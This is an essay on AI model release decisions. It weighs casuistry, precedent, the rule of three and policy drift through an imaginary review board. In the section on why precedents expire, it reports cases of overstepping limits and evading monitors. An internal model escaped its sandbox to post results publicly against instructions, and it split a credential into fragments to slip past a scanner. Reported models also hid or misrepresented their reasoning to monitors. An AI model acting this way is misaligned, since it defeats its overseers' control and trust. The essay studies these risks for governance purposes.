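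The engineer needs to know what a model has done to catch worse problems early. Fazl Barez likewise told the Science Media Centre that without an accurate account "effective oversight becomes much harder". The lawyer objects that a user who lets an assistant book a flight has not agreed to let it read her email, and that she can't complain about an intrusion she never hears of. The social worker thinks of someone who lets the assistant pay the bills and finds the rent money gone. The general does not want software that oversteps its orders inside a military supplier's network.

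The librarian is the hardest to win over, because she thinks people should have new technology unless there is a strong reason against it. But the public still had GPT-6 Astra, so she might vote with the others if OpenAI agreed to publish the test results so that outsiders could learn from the failure.

The thought experiment makes it plausible that real people with these priorities could vote this way without anyone giving up a priority, but it can't establish that they would.

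The board voted five to none against release, but it might split three to two at the next meeting if OpenAI proposes to offer the same model only to users who have read a plain warning and accepted the risk. The lawyer may now vote for release, because her main objection was the lack of consent, and the librarian would probably join her. The social worker doubts that people read warnings. The general points out that a user cannot consent on behalf of everyone else on the network. The engineer wants evidence that OpenAI has found the cause of the problem because, as Barez also warned, training a model to do better on the test that exposed a fault may not remove the fault.

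### Who should get Mythos?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. All five members might accept the general plan, and even the librarian can see the case for a few months' head start. But the board's decision is incomplete until someone chooses the organizations.

Suppose one place is left and there are three applicants: a company that writes software for fighter jets, volunteers who maintain a free program used on millions of servers, and a chain of rural hospitals with old computers. The general chooses the jet company. The librarian chooses the volunteers, whose work anyone can use. The social worker chooses the hospitals. The lawyer won't choose until the board has published its criteria and given rejected applicants a way to appeal. The engineer would rather leave the place empty, because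 each added organization is one more that a thief could steal access from.

More tests of Mythos would not settle this disagreement. Some facts about the applicants, such as how many hospitals depend on the volunteers' program, would help and might persuade the social worker to switch. The general could accept the same facts and still think the jets matter more.

The members also disagree about how much it matters that the plan may leave some people unprotected. When a partner fixes a flaw in a common operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits, but a hospital whose scanner runs on software its manufacturer no longer supports may get no fix. The engineer can accept this to keep Mythos away from attackers, while the social worker considers it a serious objection to the plan.

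Finally, the partners gain a tool that their competitors lack, and Anthropic gains the power to choose the partners. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls this kind of choice "a new form of power" but says the better arrangement is not obvious, since forcing a company to sell to its competitors also has drawbacks. The lawyer and the librarian would worry about this most, while the general might worry only that the power belongs to a company instead of the government.

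### Changing one circumstance

If a single fact about the Mythos decision changes, some members change their votes and others do not.

| Member | Selected partners only | Open weights instead | A rival has already released an equal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes, but very few | No | Undecided |
| Lawyer | Yes, with published criteria | No | Keep it restricted |
| Librarian | Yes, for a short time | Undecided | Release it to everyone |
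| General | Yes, with defense suppliers first | No | Depends on the rival's country |
| Social worker | Yes, including hospitals | No | Offer it to all defenders |

Open weights would remove two problems with the original plan, since nobody would have to pick partners and Anthropic would gain no lasting control over who could use the model. But attackers would get Mythos at the same time as defenders, and Anthropic could never withdraw it. Only the librarian is likely to hesitate before rejecting open release.

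The board could vote quite differently on a weaker model. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it and Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had never called for a ban, and he described less capable open models as "a public good". The general might have signed, because Chinese developers dominate the field and restrictions on American models could leave it to them.

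If a rival has already released an equally capable model to the public, withholding Mythos no longer keeps these abilities from attackers, and a hospital without access is worse off than before. This moves the social worker and the librarian toward release, because they judge the decision by the difference it makes. The lawyer still objects, because she is judging Anthropic's own conduct, and another company's willingness to endanger strangers does not give Anthropic permission to do it.

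The general could find allies for either delaying or going ahead with a release. In June 2026, after the White House had asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models would undermine the country's strategy for winning the AI race (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

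The engineer is torn, because one more release adds little danger if the rival's model is already out, but a developer who always reasons this way will never hold anything back. Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 raised the same worry. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) describes the change as part of a wider loosening of safeguards under competition, and reports a warning from Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that "race conditions" can lead to reckless decisions.

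### Values, probabilities and comparisons

Two members who vote differently may disagree about what matters, about how likely a harm is, or about which earlier case the new one resembles. They can easily mistake one kind of disagreement for another.

Suppose two board members agree that a particular disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a release would be good. Both should then reject the release if it adds more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of the disaster. If one puts the added chance at 1 in 200 and the other at 1 in 20,000, the first votes no and the second votes yes, even though they have the same values. Now suppose both put the chance at 1 in 2,000, but one thinks the disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as the release would be good. That member votes no and the other votes yes, this time only because their values differ. They can find out which kind of disagreement they have by each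 voting again with the other's estimate of the chance. The lawyer may still vote no at any estimate above some small risk, because she doesn't think benefits to users can make up for endangering people who never agreed to the risk.

Experts' estimates differ enough to cause such splits. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something comparably bad by 2100. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, put the chance at 20 percent. The skeptics, mostly generalists with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.12 percent. These estimates concern AI as a whole and predate the models and security incidents of 2026. But two board members who start this far apart can reach opposite conclusions about a release from the same test result.

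Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, traced such disputes to their premises. They used several AI models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists. They looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. On existential risk, 40 percent of the roots concerned causes and effects, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent present facts and only 11 percent values. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

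This is good news for a mixed board, because evidence can change a forecast more easily than a value. But nearly everyone is against extinction, so a debate about it leaves little room for values to differ. The researchers found a different pattern when guests discussed AI companions. Values accounted for about a third of those disagreements, though the sample was small. Andrew Huberman, a neuroscientist, did not dispute evidence that AI companions reduce loneliness, but he questioned whether relief from an artificial partner was the kind of good that human company provides. The choice between the fighter jets and the hospitals is closer to the argument about companions than to the one about extinction.

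Podcast guests may also leave their real motives unsaid. Koçak and colleagues had AI models infer unstated premises, including more than 40 percent of the premises about values, but a guest who is hiding a motive may not leave enough clues. In their defense, they note that when concerned and skeptical forecasters discussed their views directly for months, they also seemed to disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. Those discussions brought the two sides little closer.

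Beliefs about AI also tend to go together. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views clustered around two pictures of AI, as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts who wanted human-level AI soon gave the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it gave the statement 1.8. Many release boards would count the ability to withdraw a model as a reason to release it, but members from these two camps would give that reason very different weight.

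The least concerned experts in Field's survey also knew the least about ideas from safety research, which suggests some disagreement comes from missing information. But people may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Only about a tenth of those invited took part, so we can't tell from the survey how common each view is.

### When people choose different precedents

None of these researchers counted disagreements about comparisons separately, and some of the disagreements they classed as being about facts or forecasts may be about comparisons. LeCun argued that people have always found countermeasures to dangerous technology, while Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Koçak and colleagues recorded a factual disagreement over whether the history of countermeasures applies to disasters that allow no second chance,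 which is also a disagreement about whether the old cases are similar enough to the new one.

Arras (2017), in *Methods in Bioethics*, describes a medical dispute of this kind. Some doctors proposed taking hearts from babies born with anencephaly, a fatal condition in which most of the brain is missing, to save babies with fatal heart defects. Supporters compared the donors to brain-dead patients, from whom surgeons already take organs. Opponents compared the donors to fetuses that cannot survive, and cited the National Commission's view that researchers must not shorten even a doomed life. Each side had a respectable line of precedents. To choose between them, a casuist would need a view about what death is and what people owe the dying, and casuistry was supposed to let a committee avoid such questions.

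The five board members could do the same with Mythos, and the comparison they choose would largely determine which partners get access. The general compares giving access to exporting arms and asks which countries are allies. The librarian thinks of the hacking tools that security researchers already share freely. The social worker thinks of a scarce vaccine, which should go first to those in most danger.

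### How far can experts agree?

An experiment with AI safety researchers gives some idea of how much people disagree even when they share a field and a purpose. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten of them to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The study measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, with whom the researcher had not discussed them.

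The researchers agreed with outsiders 53 percent of the time before the discussions and 49 percent afterwards, about what chance would produce. Agreement was higher, at 68 percent, only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other experts would agree with the researcher in 77 percent of these.

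The 77 percent figure therefore measures agreement on the clearest comparisons, and a release board would agree less often if most of its cases were closer. The results also fit the record of the English ethics committees, which could discuss a study carefully and still reach a different verdict from a committee in another city. However, judging research proposals differs from judging a dangerous model, and ten researchers are a small sample.

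Transcripts of the discussions show some of the reasons. In 23 percent of the disagreements, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. In 21 percent, they weighted qualities such as importance and novelty differently. In 17 percent, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent, one did not know of relevant earlier work. A board could resolve the last two kinds of disagreement by rereading the documents and checking the record, without discussing ethics.

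### The staff dispute of November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (November 24, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her about models that were hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors.

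None of the employees who hold this view wants to release these models now, but they disagree about what should happen next. Some think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They seem to disagree mostly about forecasts. One researcher argued that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, and that many current safety methods will then stop working. A colleague who expected better methods to arrive first could share all of that researcher's values and still want to continue training new models.

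Another proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies, perhaps while selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics. The imaginary board would split much as it did over Mythos. The engineer would agree with the Anthropic spokesperson who told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", since the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. The librarian and the lawyer would object that a few companies would have the most powerful technology to themselves. The social worker might be satisfied if the proposal kept scammers away from the models.

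Mills's sources also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which is a disagreement about values, or at least a suspicion of one. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. We can't tell from anonymous interviews how many employees take each side.

### Does a release board have a patient?

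Eric Beresford argues in *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* that studying a case rarely brings agreement among people who disagree about the goods at stake. This helps explain why the imaginary board agreed about one model and split over the other.

In the GPT-6.1 Astra case, all five members could start from the interests of the user, whom the model was supposed to serve and served badly. The user was much like a hospital patient, whose good matters to all the staff even when they disagree about treatment. The Mythos case has nobody in that position, because the benefits and risks fall on hospitals, armies, rival companies and strangers. The members do all want to prevent mass death. That shared aim is enough for them to agree to keep Mythos from the public for now, but they can't use it to decide which applicant should get the last place.

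Arras adds that people can disagree about what their own past decisions mean. The political theorist Michael Walzer concluded from public programs such as Medicare and Medicaid that Americans had already committed themselves to providing health care according to need. Arras shared Walzer's politics but pointed out that someone else could see the same programs as grudging exceptions to a free market. He thought casuistry could not decide between these readings without a principle of justice. A later board could also read the Mythos decision in two ways. The social worker might take it to mean that those who protect the public should get dangerous tools first, while the librarian might take it to mean that a company may give a valuable tool to whomever it likes. A small water company asking for access to the next model would have a strong claim under the first reading and none under the second.

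Arras still saw some use in casuistry. Comparing cases can rule out some answers even when several remain, and he noted that doctors, judges and medical societies had reached broad agreement on much of the care of dying patients, though not on abortion. He also suggested that people feel less aggrieved when they lose an argument about a single case than when their deepest principles are rejected, which matters for a board whose members have to work together on the next model.

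Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, who study AI policy, were more hopeful. In 2021 they argued that people worried about AI's present harms and those worried about its long-term dangers should look for incompletely theorized agreements on particular policies. They thought this made sense when a practical problem was urgent and the disagreement looked impossible to resolve soon. They cited scientists whose united opposition to missile defenses helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. A public quarrel among nanotechnology researchers in the early 2000s may have reduced that field's political influence.

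One of their examples is close to a release decision. Some people want AI researchers to be more careful about what they publish because language models can spread misinformation. Others want the same care because open research could eventually spread far more dangerous systems. Both groups can support the same norms of caution, and so could the social worker and the engineer.

But Stix and Maas were writing about a political coalition, which can campaign on the issues that unite its members and say nothing about the rest. A release board has to decide on whatever model the company has just trained. Stix and Maas also warned that such agreements can break down unexpectedly because nobody has worked out their limits, and that a careless one may be no more than a vague principle such as responsible development. They proposed tying each agreement to a concrete action. In the Mythos case, that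 would mean agreeing on the list of partners, which the five members could not do.

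## What can precedent say about a harm that has never happened?

The five board members could argue about who should get Mythos because they all knew what happens when attackers break into a hospital. They have no such knowledge of the harms the engineer fears most, such as a pandemic someone creates with a model's help or a model that permanently escapes its developer's control, because no release has caused either one.

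This is a problem for casuistry because people usually need to know how similar cases turned out before nearly everyone accepts a verdict. A driver who gets home safely after ten drinks still did wrong, but people are sure of that because other drunk drivers have killed people. A board reviewing a model that might help start a pandemic can find plenty of releases that ended well and none that ended in mass death. Jonsen's line of cases therefore has no clearly wrong release to start from for this kind of harm.

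### What a clean record proves

A board might reply that all those good outcomes are evidence of safety. Some surgeons made similar claims for keyhole surgery, reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that a complication they had never seen could still happen, and recommended the "rule of three": if something has not happened in *n* attempts, its chance per attempt could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence.

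If each release has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that *n* releases in a row are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, or 10 percent for 30 releases. This is an approximate upper bound on *p* rather than an estimate of it, because at any higher chance, 30 harmless releases in a row would happen less than one time in twenty.

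| Chance of catastrophe per release | Chance that 30 releases are all harmless |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 97% |

Thirty harmless releases are good evidence against a 10 percent chance of catastrophe per release, but they barely help distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. The difference matters because at 1 percent, the next 30 releases would have about a one in four chance of including a catastrophe. A board would need about 3,000 harmless releases to have similarly good evidence against a 0.1 percent chance.

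The rule of three ignores prior knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for medical scans that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent for the rate of such reactions. But doctors know that the old dye causes them in about 0.15 percent of patients, and someone who expects the new dye to be roughly similar can reach a limit of about 0.11 percent from the same 167 patients.

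A release board has no comparable earlier case to base its estimates on, so its members have to supply their own starting estimates, which may differ enormously. Suppose one member expects a catastrophe in 1 of every 20 releases, and holds this view about as firmly as if she had seen one catastrophe in 20 releases. Another expects 1 in 1,000, about as firmly as if he had seen one in 1,000 releases. After 30 harmless releases, the first should lower her estimate to 1 in 50 and the second should lower his to 1 in 1,030, which leaves them still about 20 times apart.

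### Why precedents expire

O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that the rule of three also requires independent events with a constant probability. Model releases don't meet those conditions. If only the last 5 of the 30 models were able to help someone design a new virus, the other 25 provide almost no evidence about that danger. With five relevant releases, the upper limit rises to 45 percent. Better safeguards might make the next release safer than the last, but the record of weaker models can't show whether those safeguards are good enough.

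As models become more capable, a precedent can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Suppose the imaginary board of seven once approved a model because the company blocks every forbidden action. The next model has the same protection, so the board would list the same factor in its favor, and the precedent would still apply under the test in Horty's reason model. But the new model may be able to reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps, which would make the protection a much weaker reason for approval.

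OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When the company let some staff use the model under monitoring, it behaved in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it.

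In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when its program ran, so the scanner never scanned the whole credential.

OpenAI's earlier models had stopped when they met such barriers. Their clean record was therefore partly due to how easily they stopped, and a board that took it as proof of a strong sandbox would have misread its precedents.

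OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can stop it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and what they missed was minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion since, but this further clean record covers only several weeks.

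This is a good argument for trying a model on a small scale first. That approach worked because the failures were small when they first appeared. A board can't count on the first failure being small with a virus that spreads or with weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Ship insurance in the 1500s

Casuists can answer that their method has done best when problems were new. In *The Return of Casuistry*, the theologian James Keenan (1996) points to the sixteenth century, when trade with the Americas and the East raised questions that older rules handled badly. For centuries, people had read a papal ruling of 1237 as forbidding insurance on ships' cargoes. Merchants who needed this insurance asked scholars at the University of Paris, including John Mair, to reconsider the ban. The scholars compared an insurer who guarantees a cargo's value with a ship's captain who guarantees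 its arrival. Everyone accepted the captain's guarantee, and the scholars found the insurer's similar enough to allow.

The example shows that people can reason well about a new practice without a new principle. But only the contract was new, since ships had been sinking for thousands of years and any merchant could say what a lost cargo cost. The worst AI risks are different because the loss itself would be unfamiliar.

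Keenan's modern example has the same limit. He asks whether a religious order should reject Simon, a 29-year-old applicant with HIV, and compares him with applicants who take a routine physical exam and with teachers whom a school wants to screen for the virus. Simon's future health was uncertain when Keenan wrote, but doctors had followed other infected people for up to 15 years, so the order could ask where Simon stood in a known course of disease.

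### Asilomar

The Asilomar conference of 1975 is a better test, because the scientists who met there were also trying to prevent a disaster that had never happened. They had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey virus, which causes tumors in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He dropped the plan after colleagues objected. In 1974 a committee he chaired called for a pause in some of this research, and scientists everywhere observed it.

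About 150 people met in California the following February to decide whether to resume. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk. The lowest of four levels required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. Researchers would also use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

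Nobody knew the risks, so the group compared the new experiments with familiar biology. If two microbes already exchanged genes in nature, combining their DNA needed only the lowest level of containment. Experiments with primate DNA needed stricter containment, because that DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The group postponed experiments with toxin genes and with organisms on the government's list of dangerous germs. It called all these ratings provisional.

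*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The biologist Stanley Cohen objected that he could not support a text without seeing its wording. The National Institutes of Health adopted the statement as interim rules the next day and did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978.

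The disaster feared from recombinant DNA research never happened. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) count "literally millions of experiments" without incident and think those who saw no risk in the work were right. Even one million comparable experiments without incident would lower the rule of three's limit to 3 in a million, which is far better evidence than 30 model releases can provide.

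The Asilomar debate over recombinant DNA closely resembles the AI case in some ways. Leading experts disagreed about a danger for which they had little data, and they required stricter safeguards for higher estimated risks, as AI companies' safety frameworks do. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) compares the two cases in detail and judges that the risks were about equally hard to assess. But Grace thought recombinant DNA was probably less novel. Doctors would fight a new germ with familiar measures such as gloves and quarantine, whereas there is no standard response to government by machines.

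The comparison is weakest on containment. The Asilomar rules relied on the assumption that the organisms would stay in the laboratory, but a company releases a model so that people will use it everywhere. That assumption is now failing in biology too. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reported from a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar that researchers now imagine engineered microbes living outdoors, for instance in concrete to repair cracks.

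Biologists could also use sealed laboratories to test whether the harms they feared would occur. Time's *Doomsday* described plans for "worst case" experiments with animal tumor viruses in a guarded trailer with airlocks. AI companies also run dangerous tests in closed environments, but OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of one. What biologists learned about a gut bacterium in 1976 still applied in 1978, but an AI company may replace its model within months, and the earlier test results may not apply to the new one.

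Finally, the conference offers little guidance about deliberate harm, because its organizers excluded military uses. Deliberate harm was the danger that most worried developers in the release decisions of 2019 to 2026. The scientists also had no products to sell yet, which must have made pausing easier.

People disagree about what Asilomar is a precedent for, even though the outcome is known. Someone could cite it to show that early caution has few drawbacks, or that experts exaggerate new dangers. Fredrickson thinks the later absence of harm should not count at all in judging a decision that people had to make without knowing the outcome. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy as the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which an AI company might find convenient.

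Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried the opposite. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for this research, and the city asked a board of seven residents to assess the danger. According to Cambridge Day (2026), they included a physician, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse, and none had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months, heard both sides like a jury, and agreed that the work should go ahead under federal guidelines and some extra restrictions.

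People with very different backgrounds reached one verdict about a harm that had never happened, which is encouraging for the imaginary board of seven. But the city manager had rejected including declared supporters and opponents, according to a letter from the City of Cambridge (1976). The residents also had a compromise already available in the federal rules.

### Imagined cases

A board that lacks a paradigm case could also invent one. Suppose the company wants to publish the weights of a model that can guide a beginner through every step of making a pandemic virus. All five members of the divided board would refuse, even the librarian. If they record that verdict before anyone has built such a model, they can later compare real models with the imagined one, and the company will find it harder to argue them out of their verdict when a launch is near.

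Nobody has built "mirror life", organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. But dozens of leading researchers have warned in a joint declaration that mirror microbes might be devastating because people would have no defense against them, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The researchers could judge this harm before it had ever happened because they could explain how it would come about.

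Imagined cases have two weaknesses. First, whoever invents the case decides the facts. In the example above, the model can certainly guide a beginner, but a real board is more likely to face a model that might be able to, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Second, people can judge only the dangers they think of. Probably no one at OpenAI would have thought to ask the board about a model that cuts a credential in half.

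Jonsen allowed for such surprises in his account of kinetics, where an unprecedented circumstance can turn an unusual case into a new paradigm. The incidents with OpenAI's long-running model might become one, since few people would now defend giving such a model wide access with a monitor that checks only one action at a time. But the first board to meet a problem has to decide without the new paradigm, and if the harm is a pandemic, later boards will have the paradigm only after the pandemic has happened.

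### When to stop comparing

A board should stop relying on comparison with settled cases when none of them involved the ability that creates the danger and the board cannot learn more from a small, reversible trial. OpenAI's long-running model met only the first condition, so limited use was a reasonable way to learn more. Publishing the weights of a model that might help a beginner cause a pandemic would meet both conditions.

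One alternative is a precautionary rule, such as "do not publish the weights unless we can rule this danger out". A board can adopt it in advance, and members who disagree about the probabilities can still apply it. But a strict enough version forbids everything. Cambridge's councillors asked scientists whether there was zero risk, and none could honestly say yes. The board therefore needs to specify the few harms the rule covers and the evidence that would be enough to rule them out.

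The other alternative is to estimate the risk explicitly, with members stating how likely they think the harm is and what they would give up to avoid it. Winkler and colleagues recommend stating the whole range of uncertainty instead of a single cautious figure, which can backfire. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder, the first positive after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's upper limit for false alarms, her chance of having the disorder was 1.8 percent, whereas their best estimate was 5.3 percent. The cautious figure therefore made the disorder look less likely. A release board could make the same mistake by exaggerating the danger of a model that hospitals need to defend themselves.

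An estimate is more useful than a precautionary rule when delay could also cause many deaths, because the rule may count only the harm from going ahead. The board has more reason to use the rule when members' estimates differ by a factor of 20 and waiting would do little harm. But choosing between them this way relies on a general principle about how to treat uncertain risks, and the board can't derive that principle from cases that have never occurred.

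The imaginary board's utilitarian will probably favor estimates, and the member who objects to imposing grave risks on strangers will favor the rule. They might still agree on the rule for open weights, the utilitarian because she distrusts her own estimates and the other member because the strangers never consented. They wouldn't need a shared moral theory for this, but they would be agreeing on a principle before they had a case.

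## How can a series of precedents lead a board astray?

A board can carefully compare each new model with past releases and still end up approving one that every member would have refused at the start. Critics of casuistry have identified four main ways this can happen. A line of decisions can drift, the people who use it can become lax, whoever describes the cases can bias the verdict, and the board can mistake common practice for good practice.

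### Many small steps

Suppose the imaginary board of seven approves a model that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The next model is 10 percent riskier. Nobody thinks this difference matters, so the board approves that one too. If this pattern continues, the risk *n* releases after the first is 1.1ⁿ in 10,000. It passes 1 in 1,000 at the 25th of these releases and 1 in 100 at the 49th. The members would probably have objected if the company had asked for a tenfold increase at once.

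| Increase in risk per release | Further releases until the risk passes 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one catastrophe in the first 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0.3% |
| 5% | 48 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 25 | 1.6% |
| 20% | 13 | 11% |

In practice the members could not even see a step of 10 percent, because no test measures the chance of a catastrophe that precisely.

Precedent does not force the board to take these steps. On the cautious *a fortiori* reading, an earlier approval binds the board only when the case for releasing the new model is at least as strong. The case for a riskier model is slightly weaker, so the board could refuse it. But the members would then have to explain why they refused this model after approving an almost identical one.

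A casuist can answer that the board is wrong to compare each model only with the previous one. Jonsen's line of cases leads away from a paradigm, and a careful casuist compares each new case with that paradigm too. If the board compares its 26th model with its first, it will find that the risk has grown more than tenfold. This works only if the board has recorded how much risk it accepted the first time.

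A company's rules can drift as well as its verdicts. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, the company narrowed that standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. In February 2026 it gave up its unconditional promise to pause.

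Each change had a plausible reason, and Anthropic has also made its policy stricter in places. It now recommends that developers of the most advanced models guard against misuse by their own staff, including the chief executive. Still, someone who compares each version only with the one before it could easily miss how far the policy has moved since 2023.

### Marginal risk and rivals' releases

Supporters of open weights often ask critics to judge a model by its "marginal risk", the danger it adds to what people can already do with other models, search engines and textbooks. This is sensible, since withholding a model protects hardly anyone if an equally dangerous one is free to download. Problems start when each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

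Suppose the best open model gives an untrained person a 2 percent chance of making a dangerous virus, and a company wants to publish one that would raise the chance to 2.2 percent. The company can truthfully say that it is adding very little risk. Once its weights are public, a second company can say the same about a model that raises the chance to 2.4 percent. If five companies do this in turn, none of them has to defend the whole increase from 2 to 3 percent. Nobody can reverse the increase either, because nobody can recall published weights. OpenAI argued this way for publishing the full GPT-2, comparing it with a version that OpenAI itself had published three months earlier.

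One remedy is to fix the baseline in the past. OpenAI's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic asks what a well-funded team could do without recruiting a world-leading specialist, and gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A rival's release cannot shift either comparison. But both companies also have clauses that let rivals' conduct affect how they handle a dangerous model.

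In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and checking that the adjustment did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) said that the framework containing the clause "remains the foundation" of its approach, but in August it announced a rewrite, so the wording may change.

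The conditions prevent a sudden collapse in standards better than a gradual one. Ten adjustments could each raise risk by less than a "meaningful" amount and still add up to a large increase. And if OpenAI only has to stay somewhat safer than a careless rival, it may lower its standards further the more careless that rival is.

Anthropic's current policy, dated July 2026, defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems add relatively little, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must report:

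- how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors';
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk, though the admission does not oblige it to stop. Readers could then follow the absolute risk from one report to the next and notice drift.

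Rivals can also raise standards. Anthropic promises that if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. It does not promise to delay a release until it has.

### Probabilism and Pascal

A board can also go wrong in a single step if it looks for a precedent that permits what the company already wants. Early modern casuists had a doctrine that made this respectable. In 1577 the Dominican theologian Bartolomé de Medina wrote that a person may follow a "probable" opinion even when the opposite opinion is more probable. "Probable" meant supported by good arguments or a reputable authority, not likely in the modern sense, and some later writers held that one serious author was enough.

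Suppose a merchant does not know whether a contract counts as usury. Nine theologians say it does and one respected theologian says it doesn't. Under the looser form of probabilism, the merchant may sign. The doctrine had a humane purpose, since it stopped a strict confessor from condemning someone who had followed a reasonable opinion. Its strictest rival, which required people to take the safer side whenever they were in doubt, would have forbidden much ordinary trade.

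Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in the *Provincial Letters*, eighteen pamphlets he published anonymously in 1656 and 1657. In several of them, a friendly Jesuit proudly shows the narrator what his order's books allow. For example, a gentleman may not fight a duel, but he may walk in the field where his challenger is waiting and defend himself if attacked. A confessor had so many authors to choose from that he could find one to suit almost any penitent.

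According to a passage from *The Abuse of Casuistry* quoted in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, Pascal complained that the casuists' ever finer cases took them "further and further away from the clear light" of Christian belief. The charge lasted at least until 1945, when an encyclopedia entry quoted in Tremblay's *The New Casuistry* (1999) gave "quibbling, rationalization, sophistry" as one meaning of "casuistry" and linked it to the Jesuits.

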